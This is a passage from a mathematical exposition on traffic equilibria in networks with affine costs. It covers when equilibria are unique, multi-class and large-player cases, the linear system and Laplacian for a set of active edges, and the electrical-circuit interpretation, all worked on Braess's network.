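The edge flow is unique exactly when $z = 0$ is the only possibility. To check this, we only need to know which of these edges are empty, because a small enough circulation can increase or reduce the flow on an edge with traffic, but no circulation can reduce it on an empty edge.

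For the two roads of cost 1, $z$ adds some amount to one road and subtracts the same amount from the other. A slightly larger network shows why empty edges matter. One road goes directly from $s$ to $t$ at cost $x$. Another, also with cost $x$, goes from $s$ to $v$, where two parallel roads of constant cost 1 continue to $t$. If the demand is 1, all traffic takes the direct road. The routes through $v$ also cost 1, so all the edges are active, but the edge flow is unique because the two constant roads are empty and there is no traffic to move from one to the other. If the demand is 1.5, 0.25 units go through $v$, and any division of them between the constant roads gives an equilibrium.

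The equilibrium flow can be unique even when several active edges have constant costs. In Braess's network, let $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ always cost 50, and let $u \to w$ always cost 10. With demand 6, the equilibrium still has 2 units on each path, now at a cost of 90. The three constant edges form no cycle, even if we ignore their directions, so they cannot support a nonzero circulation.

Suppose constant active edges form a cycle. Each such edge $(v,w)$ has $b_e = \pi_w - \pi_v$, so as we go around the cycle, the offsets of the edges we follow forwards have the same sum as the offsets of those we follow backwards. Offsets chosen at random would almost never satisfy this equation, but real data may well satisfy it, for example if all the travel times are whole minutes.

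The set of equilibria is convex, as Verbree and Cherukuri (2023) note in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*. Any mixture of two equilibria is therefore an equilibrium, so a network has either one or infinitely many. A feasible flow is an equilibrium if and only if it has the same edge costs as a known equilibrium and sends all traffic along minimum-cost paths. Verbree and Cherukuri omit the second condition, but it is necessary. If two parallel roads have constant costs 1 and 2, every split of the traffic gives the same edge costs, but only the split that leaves the second road empty is an equilibrium.

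The remaining case is that of free directed cycles. Klimm and Warode use the fact that any feasible edge flow is a sum of flows on simple paths and flows around cycles. Because the model allows only simple paths, traffic cannot circulate indefinitely, and no edge can carry more than $d$ units.

The equilibrium edge flows can still differ on free edges. Let $s \to u$, $s \to v$, $u \to t$ and $v \to t$ each cost $x$, let $u \to v$ and $v \to u$ be free, and let the demand be 2. At equilibrium, one unit can take $s \to u \to t$ and the other $s \to v \to t$, leaving the free edges empty. The two units can also take the simple paths $s \to u \to v \to t$ and $s \to v \to u \to t$, which puts 1 unit on each free edge. Because moving between $u$ and $v$ is free in both directions, we can merge them into one vertex, which removes this ambiguity.

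### When users respond differently to congestion

The uniqueness proof assumed that everyone on an edge experiences the same slope. Suppose instead that there are several classes of users, and that edge $e$ costs class $i$ an amount $a_e^i x_e + b_e^i$, where $x_e$ is still the total traffic. Write $x_e^i$ for the part of this traffic that belongs to class $i$. Adding the variational inequalities of all classes at two equilibria $x$ and $y$ now gives

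$$\sum_e (x_e - y_e) \sum_i a_e^i \,(x_e^i - y_e^i) \le 0 .$$

If all classes have the same slopes, the sum is the earlier sum of squares, so the same conclusions follow. Offsets may differ between classes because they cancel. For example, one driver may dislike tolls and another may like a scenic road. More generally, Milchtaich states that for increasing costs, the total flow on every edge and each user's equilibrium cost are unique if users' costs differ only by constants. But if the slopes differ, an edge's term in the sum can be negative. This happens when traffic on the edge increases while the users most sensitive to congestion leave it.

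Milchtaich gives an example with affine costs. The network consists of two pairs of parallel roads in series, as before, plus a road $e_5$ directly from the origin to the destination. Roads $e_1$ and $e_2$ form the first pair, and $e_3$ and $e_4$ the second. Taking $e_5$ costs every user $6x$, where $x$ is the fraction of all users on it. Each class has one other affordable route:

| Class | Share of users | Other route | Cost of its two roads |
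| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 3/7 | $e_2$, then $e_3$ | $6/7 + 3x$ and $3x$ |
| II | 2/7 | $e_2$, then $e_4$ | $8x$ and $x$ |
| III | 2/7 | $e_1$, then $e_3$ | $x$ and $8x$ |

In one equilibrium, class I takes the direct road and the other two classes take their other routes. The direct road then costs $6 \cdot 3/7 = 18/7$. Class I's other route would cost the same, $6/7 + 6/7 + 6/7$, and the routes of classes II and III each cost $16/7 + 2/7 = 18/7$. In another equilibrium, everyone uses their other option. The direct road now carries 4/7 of the users and costs 24/7. Class I's route costs $6/7 + 9/7 + 9/7 = 24/7$, and the other classes would also face a cost of 24/7 if they left the direct road. Every user is worse off than in the first equilibrium. Mixtures of the two are also equilibria, so the equilibrium cost can be anything from 18/7 to 24/7.

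Edge $e_2$ shows how the proof fails. From the lower-cost equilibrium to the higher-cost one, the flow of class I on this edge, where its slope is 3, rises by 3/7, and the flow of class II, where its slope is 8, falls by 2/7. The total flow rises by 1/7, but the changes weighted by slope add up to $9/7 - 16/7 = -1$, so the edge contributes the product of the two, $-1/7$. Edge $e_3$ also contributes $-1/7$, and the other three edges contribute $+2/7$ in total, so the whole sum is zero although the flows have changed.

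This example depends on the constant being exactly 6/7, but multiple equilibria do not generally require such a coincidence. Milchtaich notes that if the constant is slightly higher, only the equilibrium with cost 18/7 remains. If it is slightly lower, only the one in which classes II and III take the direct road remains, and everyone's cost is above 18/7. Making one road slightly slower for one class can therefore lower everyone's cost. Milchtaich also changes several of the numbers together to make both equilibria strict, meaning that every user would do worse by switching, and both then survive small changes to the costs. Differences in slope alone can also produce multiple equilibria, since another of his examples has three classes whose costs have no constant terms, with equilibrium costs of 0.75 and 0.775.

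When users can have different cost functions, uniqueness also depends on the shape of the network. Milchtaich calls a network nearly parallel if it has a single route, or two routes that share only their endpoints, or if it can be built from two such routes by adding one or more parallel paths between the same two vertices. He proves that edge flows are unique for every choice of strictly increasing cost functions if and only if the network is nearly parallel or consists of nearly parallel networks connected in series. In any other network, some choice of cost functions gives several equilibria with different costs for some users.

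Braess's network is nearly parallel because the edge $u \to w$ is a path added between two routes. It therefore has unique edge flows even if its users differ in this way, although it is the standard example of inefficient equilibria. Two pairs of parallel roads in series also guarantee unique edge flows, so the three-class example depends on the direct road. The theorem is about undirected networks, in which a ban on travelling one way along an edge is treated as a very high cost. If the directions are fixed in advance, some networks outside Milchtaich's class also guarantee uniqueness.

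To guarantee uniqueness, the costs must be strictly increasing for every class. Suppose there are two parallel roads, and each always costs 1 for a first class of 2 units and $x$ for a second class of 1 unit, where $x$ is the total flow on that road. If the first class all takes one road, the second class takes the other, at a cost of 1. If the first class splits evenly, so does the second, and its cost is 1.5. Both outcomes are equilibria, because the first class's cost is 1 on either road.

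### When players control large flows

Equilibria can also be non-unique if each player controls a sizeable flow, as a shipping company might, and splits it among paths to minimise its own total cost. Such a player takes into account how its traffic slows the rest of its own flow. Shimkin reports in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* that Milchtaich's condition on network shape also applies to such players if their costs may differ.

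Bhaskar and colleagues found the first examples of multiple equilibria in which all players have the same cost on an edge. One example has two players, who control about 1,425 and 285 units, on Braess's network with a direct road added. Some of the costs are piecewise linear, with a kink where the slope increases. The total flow on each edge differs by at most 5 units between the two equilibria, but that is enough to cross the kinks. The larger player's marginal cost, the increase in its total cost per extra unit sent, is 1,360 in one equilibrium and about 1,170 in the other.

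Shared affine costs don't allow this. If all slopes are positive, adding the players' variational inequalities gives

$$\sum_e a_e \Big[ (x_e - y_e)^2 + \sum_i (x_e^i - y_e^i)^2 \Big] \le 0 ,$$

so not only the total flow on every edge is unique, but also each player's share of it. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, determines how far one can go beyond affine costs. He considers smooth, nondecreasing costs $f$ for which $x f(x)$ is convex. With $n \ge 2$ players, uniqueness is guaranteed if every edge cost satisfies

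$$x f''(x) \le \Big(2 + \frac{4}{n-1}\Big) f'(x)$$

and $f(x) + x f'(x)$ is strictly increasing. If a cost function violates either condition, some network whose edge costs are scaled and shifted copies of it has more than one equilibrium. For a cost like $x^p$, the inequality allows powers up to 7 with two players and up to 5 with three, and it allows powers up to 3 with any number of players. Affine costs with positive slope satisfy both conditions easily, since $f'' = 0$. Constant costs satisfy the inequality but not the other condition, and large players can indeed divide their traffic between two roads of constant cost 1 as arbitrarily as small ones can.

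## The linear system for a given set of active edges

So far, we have guessed the equilibrium in Braess's network and checked that it satisfies Wardrop's condition. If we know which edges are active, we can compute it. The cost of an active edge equals the difference between the potentials of its endpoints, and with affine costs this is a linear equation.

### Equations and inequalities

Let $A$ be the set of edges that we take to be active. The unknowns are the flows on these edges and the vertex potentials, and the equations are

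$$\pi_v + a_e x_e + b_e = \pi_w \quad \text{for every } e = (v,w) \in A,$$

$$\sum_{e \text{ into } v} x_e - \sum_{e \text{ out of } v} x_e = \beta_v \quad \text{for every vertex } v \ne s,$$

together with $\pi_s = 0$ and $x_e = 0$ for every edge outside $A$. Here $\beta_t = d$, and $\beta_v = 0$ at all other vertices. We can leave out the balance at $s$ because it follows from the others: each edge's flow leaves one vertex and enters another, so inflow minus outflow sums to zero over all vertices.

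If the network has $n$ vertices, the unknowns are $|A|$ flows and $n-1$ potentials. There are equally many equations, $|A|$ for the edges and $n-1$ for flow balance. For Braess's network with all five edges in $A$, the system has eight equations in eight unknowns. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, and the next section gives the conditions for uniqueness.

An equilibrium must also satisfy two sets of inequalities:

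$$x_e \ge 0 \ \text{ for } e \in A, \qquad \pi_w - \pi_v \le b_e \ \text{ for } e = (v,w) \notin A .$$

The flow on every edge in $A$ must be nonnegative, and no edge outside $A$ may provide a lower-cost route. An edge outside $A$ carries no flow, so its cost equals its offset. A solution of the equations that passes both tests satisfies the edge conditions derived earlier from the Lagrangian, so it is an equilibrium.

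A wrong choice of $A$ can fail either test. If $A$ contains all five edges of Braess's network and the demand is 2, the equations give $\pi_t \approx 82.5$ and a flow of $-18/13$ on both $u \to t$ and $s \to w$. In the real equilibrium, all traffic takes the middle path at a cost of 52. If the demand is 6 and $A$ omits only $u \to w$, the equations give the 3–3 split, with potentials 30, 53 and 83 at $u$, $w$ and $t$. No flow is negative, but the empty edge $u \to w$ costs only 10, which is less than the potential difference $\pi_w - \pi_u = 23$.

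*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) separates the equations from the inequalities in the same way. It considers only sets $A$ that contain a path from $s$ to every vertex. The true active set has this property whenever every vertex can be reached from $s$, because all edges on a cheapest path from $s$ are active. Without this property, some potentials could be undetermined. For example, if no edge of $A$ touches a vertex, that vertex's potential appears in no edge equation.

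### Matrix form

Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of the edges in $A$, and let $\hat\Gamma$ be their incidence matrix without the row for $s$. Each column of $\hat\Gamma$ has a $+1$ in the row of the vertex that the edge enters and a $-1$ in the row of the vertex that it leaves. For Braess's network, with the edges in the order $s \to u$, $u \to t$, $s \to w$, $w \to t$, $u \to w$ and the rows in the order $u$, $w$, $t$,

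$$\hat\Gamma = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\hat\Gamma$ by the edge flows gives inflow minus outflow at each vertex. Multiplying its transpose by the potentials gives the potential difference along each edge. With $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\beta$ for the vectors without their entries for $s$, the equations become

$$D x - \hat\Gamma^{\top} \hat\pi = -b, \qquad \hat\Gamma x = \hat\beta ,$$

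or, as a single system with a symmetric matrix,

$$\begin{bmatrix} D & \hat\Gamma^{\top} \\ \hat\Gamma & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ -\hat\pi \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -b \\ \hat\beta \end{bmatrix}.$$

Griesbach and colleagues print the system with $+\hat\pi$ where it should have $-\hat\pi$, although their edge equations have the same signs as the ones above. This error doesn't affect the flows or whether the matrix is invertible, but solving the system as printed gives potentials with the wrong sign.

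The system also gives the conditions for minimising the Beckmann potential over all flows on $A$ that meet the demand, if flows are allowed to be negative. This explains the strange answer at demand 2, where the potential can be as low as about 37 with negative flows allowed but is at least 62 for every nonnegative flow.

### Eliminating the flows

If all slopes on $A$ are positive, each edge equation gives the flow in terms of the potentials:

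$$x_e = \frac{\pi_w - \pi_v - b_e}{a_e}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = D^{-1}\left(\hat\Gamma^{\top}\hat\pi - b\right).$$

Substituting this into the balance equations leaves a system for the potentials alone:

$$\hat L\,\hat\pi = \hat\beta + \hat\Gamma D^{-1} b, \qquad \hat L = \hat\Gamma D^{-1} \hat\Gamma^{\top} .$$

The matrix $\hat L$ is the reduced Laplacian. Its diagonal entry for a vertex is the sum of $1/a_e$ over the active edges at that vertex. Its off-diagonal entry for two vertices is minus the sum of $1/a_e$ over the active edges between them, or zero if there are none. The directions of the edges affect only the right-hand side, where each active edge adds $b_e/a_e$ at its end and subtracts it at its start.

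Each row still expresses flow balance at one vertex. At $u$ in Braess's network, for example, the inflow from $s$ is $\pi_u/10$, and the outflows to $t$ and $w$ are $\pi_t - \pi_u - 50$ and $\pi_w - \pi_u - 10$. Setting inflow equal to outflow and collecting terms gives the first of these three equations for demand 6, and the balances at $w$ and $t$ give the other two:

$$\begin{aligned}
2.1\,\pi_u - \pi_w - \pi_t &= -60 \\
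-\pi_u + 2.1\,\pi_w - 0.1\,\pi_t &= 60 \\
-\pi_u - 0.1\,\pi_w + 1.1\,\pi_t &= 56
\end{aligned}$$

The 56 consists of the demand of 6 and the 50 that comes from the offset of $u \to t$.

To solve the system by hand, take $\pi_t = 2.1\pi_u - \pi_w + 60$ from the equation for $u$ and substitute it into the other two. This gives

$$-1.21\,\pi_u + 2.2\,\pi_w = 66, \qquad 1.31\,\pi_u - 1.2\,\pi_w = -10 .$$

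The left equation gives $\pi_w = 30 + 0.55\,\pi_u$, and the right one then becomes $0.65\,\pi_u = 26$. So $\pi_u = 40$, $\pi_w = 52$ and $\pi_t = 92$, the values that Braess and colleagues state for their example. The flows follow edge by edge:

| Edge | $(\pi_w - \pi_v - b_e)/a_e$ | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s \to u$ | $(40 - 0 - 0)/10$ | 4 |
| $u \to t$ | $(92 - 40 - 50)/1$ | 2 |
| $s \to w$ | $(52 - 0 - 50)/1$ | 2 |
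| $w \to t$ | $(92 - 52 - 0)/10$ | 4 |
| $u \to w$ | $(52 - 40 - 10)/1$ | 2 |

No flow is negative, and there are no edges outside $A$ to check, so this is the equilibrium.

Demand and offsets appear only on the right-hand side. A fixed toll, like those in the pricing problem of Anjos and Neto, is added to the offset, so we can reuse the matrix for different tolls as long as $A$ stays the same.

Uncertainty about demand doesn't change the matrix either. Griesbach and colleagues consider drivers who choose a route before they know how much traffic there will be. Suppose a share $p_e$ of drivers uses edge $e$ every day. A driver who is on the road then expects the edge to cost

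$$a_e\, p_e\, \frac{\mathbb E[d^2]}{\mathbb E[d]} + b_e ,$$

which is what it would cost if the demand were always $\mathbb E[d^2]/\mathbb E[d]$. If the demand in Braess's network is 2 on half of all days and 6 on the other half, we should solve the system for a demand of 5, although the average is 4. More drivers are on the road on busy days, so a typical trip takes place in heavier traffic than there is on a typical day. The potential at $t$ for demand 5 is about 89.6, which is the average cost of a trip.

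When some active edges have constant costs, we can't divide by their slopes, but the original equations still hold. In the earlier variant of Braess's network, $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ have a constant cost of 50, and $u \to w$ has a constant cost of 10. If all edges are active, the equations for these three edges give $\pi_w = 50$, so $\pi_u = 40$ and $\pi_t = 90$, whatever the demand. The two remaining edge equations then give the flows on $s \to u$ and $w \to t$, and the balance equations give the other three flows.

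Nonlinear costs lead to a similar matrix. *NLF* (2026) treats equilibria in networks with general convex costs as resistor networks, where the weight of an edge is one over the slope of its cost at the current flow. The Laplacian changes with the solution, so a single linear solve is not enough. Affine costs have the same slope at every flow, so the Laplacian can change only if $A$ does.

### The electrical reading

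These equations are those of an electrical circuit in which a current of $d$ amperes enters at $s$ and leaves at $t$. The flow $x_e$ is the current through edge $e$, and flow balance is Kirchhoff's current law, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it.

The slope $a_e$ acts as a resistance. By Ohm's law, a current $x_e$ through a resistance $a_e$ causes a voltage drop of $a_e x_e$, just as a flow of $x_e$ causes a congestion delay of $a_e x_e$. The Laplacian therefore contains the conductance $1/a_e$, which is high for edges whose delay grows slowly with flow.

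The voltage at $v$, measured from $s$, is the negative of the vertex potential, $-\pi_v$, because current flows towards lower voltage while travel time from $s$ increases along a driver's route. The total voltage drop from $s$ to $t$ is therefore $\lambda = \pi_t$.

The offset $b_e$ is a voltage source in series with the resistor, opposing current in the edge's direction. The potential drops by $b_e$ volts across this source whatever the current, as it does across a battery being charged. If all offsets are zero, the circuit has only resistors.

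With only resistors and sources, current could run in either direction, so the equations can produce negative flows. To make an edge one-way, we add an ideal diode, which conducts without loss in one direction and blocks the other. When the diode blocks, no current flows and the voltage drop along the edge can be anything up to $b_e$, which is the inequality for an edge outside $A$. Klimm and Warode do the same by treating a one-way road as a two-way road whose cost is minus infinity for negative flow. Driving backwards reverses the sign of the cost, so a driver going the wrong way would incur an infinite cost.

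The Beckmann potential also has an electrical meaning. A resistor turns power $a_e x_e^2$ into heat and a source absorbs power $b_e x_e$, so $\Phi$ is half the heat plus the power absorbed by the sources. With no offsets, minimising $\Phi$ is Thomson's principle. In *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, Lu and Miller (2026) state this principle as current minimising the total dissipated power, given the currents that enter and leave at each vertex. They apply it to street grids with identical edges. Because the streets are one-way, they minimise only over nonnegative flows, so the unrestricted electrical minimum is a lower bound on theirs.

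People have also used real circuits to demonstrate Braess's paradox. *Paradoxical behaviour of mechanical and electrical networks* (Cohen and Horowitz, 1991) describes a circuit of resistors and Zener diodes in which adding a path for current increases the voltage drop across the whole circuit. A Zener diode, connected in reverse, starts to conduct only at a certain voltage and then holds roughly that voltage, so it can act as an offset without a battery. In *Observation of the Braess Paradox in Electric Circuits*, Ladimer Nagurney solved the nodal equations for such a circuit, then built several from resistors and diodes and measured the increase in voltage. The diodes on inactive edges block current, so we can build such a circuit without knowing which edges are active. To solve the linear system on paper, we first have to find $A$, and a later section explains how.

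### A formula for the equilibrium cost

A standard result about circuits, Thévenin's theorem, says that any network of resistors and voltage sources behaves, when seen from two terminals, like a single resistor in series with a single source. For a fixed set $A$, the equilibrium cost should therefore have the form

$$\lambda = R\,d + h .$$

To find $R$ and $h$, we set all offsets to zero and send one unit of current from $s$ to $t$ through the edges of $A$. Let $i_e$ be the resulting current on edge $e$ and $\varphi_v$ the potential at vertex $v$, with $\varphi_s = 0$. Then $a_e i_e = \varphi_w - \varphi_v$ on every edge $e = (v,w)$ of $A$.

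The derivation uses one identity. Suppose flows $y_e$ carry $q$ units from $s$ to $t$ and balance at all other vertices. For any numbers $\psi_v$,

$$\sum_{e=(v,w)} y_e(\psi_w - \psi_v) = q\,(\psi_t - \psi_s),$$

because the sum contains each $\psi_v$ multiplied by inflow minus outflow at $v$, which is zero except at $s$ and $t$. Now multiply the edge equation $\pi_w - \pi_v = a_e x_e + b_e$ by $i_e$ and add over all edges of $A$. By the identity, the left-hand side adds up to $\pi_t - \pi_s = \lambda$, so

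$$\lambda = \sum_{e \in A} a_e i_e x_e + \sum_{e \in A} b_e i_e .$$

In the first sum, replace $a_e i_e$ by $\varphi_w - \varphi_v$ and use the identity again, this time with the flows $x_e$. The sum equals $d\,\varphi_t$. Therefore

$$R = \varphi_t, \qquad h = \sum_{e \in A} b_e i_e .$$

The number $R$ is the effective resistance between $s$ and $t$, and it is the entry of $\hat L^{-1}$ in the row and column of $t$. *Electrical Flows, Laplacian Systems, and Faster Approximation of Maximum Flow* (2010) likewise defines effective resistance as the potential difference under a unit current, and notes that it equals the energy of that current, $\sum_e a_e i_e^2$.

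If $A$ is a single path, the unit current is 1 on each of its edges, so $R$ is the sum of the slopes and $h$ the sum of the offsets. For the middle path in Braess's network this gives $\lambda = 21d + 10$, which is 52 at demand 2. With all five edges in $A$, we solve the three equations for the potentials again, now with right-hand sides 0, 0 and 1. The result is $\varphi_u = 20/13$, $\varphi_w = 11/13$ and $\varphi_t = 31/13$, and so:

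| Edge | Unit current $i_e$ | $a_e i_e^2$ | $b_e i_e$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s \to u$ | $2/13$ | $40/169$ | 0 |
| $u \to t$ | $11/13$ | $121/169$ | $550/13$ |
| $s \to w$ | $11/13$ | $121/169$ | $550/13$ |
| $w \to t$ | $2/13$ | $40/169$ | 0 |
| $u \to w$ | $-9/13$ | $81/169$ | $-90/13$ |
| Sum | | $31/13$ | $1010/13$ |

At demand 6 the formula gives $\lambda = (6 \cdot 31 + 1010)/13 = 92$, as it should.

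The unit current on an edge is the change in its flow when demand rises by one unit and $A$ stays the same. It is negative on $u \to w$, so the flow there falls as demand rises. The flow itself is still positive, with 2 units travelling from $u$ to $w$.

The negative current also means that a higher offset on $u \to w$ lowers everyone's cost. Each extra minute of offset changes $\lambda$ by $-9/13$. If we raise the offset from 10 to 23, $\lambda$ falls from 92 to 83 and the flow on the edge falls to zero. The resulting equilibrium is the same 3–3 split that we get by removing the edge.

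A higher slope on $u \to w$ has the same kind of effect. With $A$ fixed, differentiating the edge equations and applying the identity once more gives

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial a_e} = i_e x_e ,$$

which is $-18/13$ for this edge at demand 6. At first sight this contradicts Rayleigh's monotonicity law, by which raising a resistance can never lower the effective resistance of a circuit. Klimm and Warode, who also call $R$ the effective travel time, explain why it doesn't. Rayleigh's law is about $R$, which is the rate at which the equilibrium cost rises with demand, while Braess's paradox is about the cost itself, which also depends on the offsets. The numbers for Braess's network make this clear:

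| Active edges | $R$ | $h$ | $\lambda$ at demand 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All except $u \to w$ | 5.5 | 50 | 83 |
| All five | 2.38 | 77.69 | 92 |

Adding the edge cuts the effective resistance by more than half, but at this demand the resulting increase in $h$ outweighs the benefit. If all offsets are zero, $h$ is zero too, and Lu and Miller show that adding an edge can't increase the total cost in that case.

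They also find that in their street grids, an added road can slow everyone down, for some choice of slopes and offsets, exactly when two conditions hold. Without the new road, a current from $s$ to $t$ must create a voltage that would drive current backwards along it, and the road must take drivers closer to the destination, counted in blocks. Braess's network isn't one of their grids, but there too the voltage would drive current backwards along the added road $u \to w$. Without that road, half of a unit current takes each outer path, so $\varphi_u = 5$ and $\varphi_w = 0.5$, and a resistor between the two would carry current from $w$ to $u$. Drivers go from $u$ to $w$ because that avoids the two offsets of 50.

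### The same system in terms of paths

We can also write the equations for path flows, without potentials. Choose a set of paths that we take to be in use, and require them all to have the same cost $\lambda$. Let $C$ be the matrix with a row for each edge and a column for each chosen path, with an entry of 1 if the path contains the edge and 0 otherwise. The edge flows are $x = Cf$, so the equations are

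$$C^{\top} D\, C f + C^{\top} b = \lambda \mathbf 1, \qquad \mathbf 1^{\top} f = d ,$$

where $D$ and $b$ now include all edges and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The entry of $C^{\top} D\,C$ for two paths is the sum of the slopes on the edges they share.

For Braess's network with demand 6, let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the flows on $s \to u \to t$ and $s \to w \to t$, and let $f_3$ be the flow on the middle path. There are four equations:

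$$\begin{aligned}
11 f_1 + 10 f_3 + 50 &= \lambda \\
11 f_2 + 10 f_3 + 50 &= \lambda \\
10 f_1 + 10 f_2 + 21 f_3 + 10 &= \lambda \\
f_1 + f_2 + f_3 &= 6
\end{aligned}$$

The first two equations give $f_1 = f_2$, so $f_3 = 6 - 2f_1$. Equating the costs of an outer path and the middle path then gives $13 f_1 = 26$, so each path carries 2 units and $\lambda = 92$.

These equations come with inequalities requiring that no path flow is negative and no other path costs less than $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues use this form to study how equilibria depend on demand. Their active path sets contain only paths with positive flow, so when there are ties, the active edges can form paths that aren't in the active path set.

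The path form is convenient for a network with three paths, and it works without change if some slopes are zero. Its drawback is its size. The table compares the number of equations in each form when we include all edges and paths:

| Network | Edge flows and potentials | Potentials only | Paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braess's network | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Ten pairs of parallel roads in a row | 30 | 10 | 1,025 |
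| Street grid of 10 by 10 blocks | 340 | 120 | 184,757 |

In the grid, all streets lead towards the corner opposite $s$, so every path consists of 20 edges, 10 in each direction, and there are 184,756 such paths. The reduced Laplacian has only 120 rows, each with at most five nonzero entries because no junction has more than four neighbours. The matrix $C^{\top} D\,C$ has far more rows, and many of its entries are nonzero because so many paths share edges.

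The inequalities are also easier to check in the edge form, where we make one comparison for each edge outside $A$. In the path form, we would have to compare $\lambda$ with the cost of every unused path or run a shortest-path algorithm, which computes vertex potentials anyway.

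## When the linear system has exactly one solution

The linear system always has as many equations as unknowns. It has exactly one solution for Braess's network, but infinitely many for two parallel roads that each have a constant cost of 1.

Uniqueness depends only on the matrix, and therefore only on the edges in $A$ and their slopes, because the demand and the offsets are on the right-hand side. *Implicit Linear Algebra and Basic Circuit Theory* (2020) proves the corresponding fact for circuits, that a linear network has a unique solution exactly when the same network does with all its sources switched off. Here, switching off the sources means setting the demand and all offsets to zero. Zero flows and zero potentials then solve the equations, so we have to check whether there is any other solution.

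### Positive slopes

Suppose first that every edge in $A$ has a positive slope. Let flows $z_e$ and potentials $p_v$, with $p_s = 0$, solve the switched-off equations:

$$a_e z_e = p_w - p_v \ \text{ for every } e = (v,w) \in A, \qquad \hat\Gamma z = 0 .$$

The edge equations give $z = D^{-1}\hat\Gamma^{\top}\hat p$, and substituting this into the balance equations gives $\hat L\,\hat p = 0$. Conversely, every solution of $\hat L\,\hat p = 0$ gives a solution of the whole system. The full matrix is therefore invertible exactly when the reduced Laplacian $\hat L$ is. Griesbach and colleagues get the same equivalence from a textbook theorem on Schur complements, since $-\hat L$ is the Schur complement of $D$ in the full matrix.

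To see when $\hat L$ is invertible, multiply it by $\hat p$ from both sides:

$$\hat p^{\top}\hat L\,\hat p = \sum_{e=(v,w)\in A} \frac{(p_w - p_v)^2}{a_e} .$$

No term on the right is negative, so the sum is zero only if $p$ has the same value at both ends of every edge in $A$. If the edges of $A$ connect all the vertices, $p$ then has the same value everywhere, and that value is zero because $p_s = 0$. The sum is therefore positive for every nonzero $\hat p$, so $\hat L$ is positive definite and hence invertible.

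If $A$ does not connect all the vertices, some group of vertices that excludes $s$ has no edge of $A$ to the rest of the network. Let $p$ be $1$ on this group and $0$ elsewhere. Then $p$ has the same value at both ends of every edge of $A$, so $\hat L\,\hat p = 0$ although $\hat p \ne 0$, and $\hat L$ is singular. The same argument gives the rank of the full Laplacian, which Klimm and Warode state as the number of vertices minus the number of connected components.

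Reversing an edge does not change $(p_w - p_v)^2$, so invertibility needs only undirected connectivity, not the directed paths from $s$ that Griesbach and colleagues require.

A disconnected $A$ causes different problems depending on whether it connects $s$ to $t$. In Braess's network, for example, if $A$ contains only $s \to u$ and $u \to t$, the equations still determine the flows and $\lambda$, but $\pi_w$ can take any value. We can leave $w$ out of the system and later set $\pi_w$ to the cost of a cheapest path from $s$ to $w$ to check the unused edges. If $A$ does not connect $s$ to $t$, the system has no solution, because the edges in $A$ cannot carry the demand from $s$ to $t$.

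The proof also relies on all slopes having the same sign. *On the invertibility of saddle-point matrices* (2026) gives an example with three variables and one constraint, in which a diagonal block with entries of both signs can make the matrix singular. The paper's condition implies that the matrix for three parallel roads is singular when the reciprocals of the slopes add up to zero, as they do for slopes of 1, 1 and $-1/2$. If two units leave the third road and one joins each of the others, the cost of all three roads rises by 1, so roads that had equal costs still do.

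### Why one potential must be fixed

The edge equations contain only differences of potentials, so they still hold if we add the same constant to every $\pi_v$, including $\pi_s$. The full Laplacian, which keeps the row and column of $s$, is therefore always singular. Each of its rows sums to zero, so multiplying it by a vector of ones gives zero. Setting $\pi_s = 0$ removes this freedom, just as choosing a ground in a circuit fixes the point from which voltages are measured.

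We also have to drop the balance equation at $s$, which follows from the others. *On the invertibility of saddle-point matrices* points out that the constraint matrix needs full rank, because a redundant constraint makes the whole matrix singular.

We could fix the potential at any other vertex instead of $s$. If we fix $\pi_t$ in Braess's network, the $3 \times 3$ matrix changes, but its determinant is still 1.43. The flows also stay the same, and all the potentials shift by the same amount. We choose $s$ because the potentials are then travel times from the origin.

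### Constant edges

If some edge $e$ in $A$ has slope zero, $1/a_e$ and $\hat L$ are undefined. The full matrix contains $a_e itself, so it is still defined and may be invertible. *On the invertibility of matrices with a double saddle-point structure* (2024) deals with the same difficulty in larger block matrices, where a Schur complement may be undefined. It shows directly that only the zero vector solves the equations with a zero right-hand side, and this method also works for traffic.

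Suppose that $A$ connects all the vertices. Then the system has exactly one solution if and only if the constant edges in $A$ contain no cycle, where a cycle may follow edges against their direction.

For the proof, take any solution $z$, $p$ of the switched-off equations. The flows $z$ balance at every vertex, including $s$, so they form a circulation. Multiply each edge equation $a_e z_e = p_w - p_v$ by $z_e$ and add:

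$$\sum_{e \in A} a_e z_e^2 = \sum_{e=(v,w) \in A} z_e (p_w - p_v) = 0 .$$

The right-hand sum is zero because it contains each $p_v$ multiplied by inflow minus outflow at $v$. So $z_e = 0$ wherever $a_e > 0$. Every edge therefore has zero slope or zero flow, so $a_e z_e = 0$ and the potentials at its two ends are equal. Since $A$ is connected, all the potentials are zero. Thus $z$ is a circulation on the constant edges, and any such circulation solves the equations.

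If the constant edges contain a cycle, we can send one unit around it, counting the flow as $-1$ on edges that we follow backwards. This is a nonzero circulation, so the matrix is singular. If they contain no cycle, every connected group of constant edges has a vertex that touches only one of them. Flow balance at that vertex forces the flow on this edge to be zero. We can then delete the edge and repeat until none are left, so the only circulation on the constant edges is zero.

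When the system is singular, the number of free parameters equals the number of independent cycles among the constant edges. *Dynamical properties of electrical circuits with fully nonlinear memristors* (2010) records this fact for loops in circuits. The number of independent cycles is the number of constant edges, minus the number of vertices, plus the number of connected pieces the constant edges form, where a vertex that touches no constant edge counts as a piece.

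A singular system may also have no solution. It has solutions exactly when the offsets, signed by edge direction, sum to zero around every cycle of constant edges, which holds if all these edges are actually active. The solutions then differ only in the flows on constant edges, so the potentials and the equilibrium cost are still unique.

### The determinant as a sum over trees

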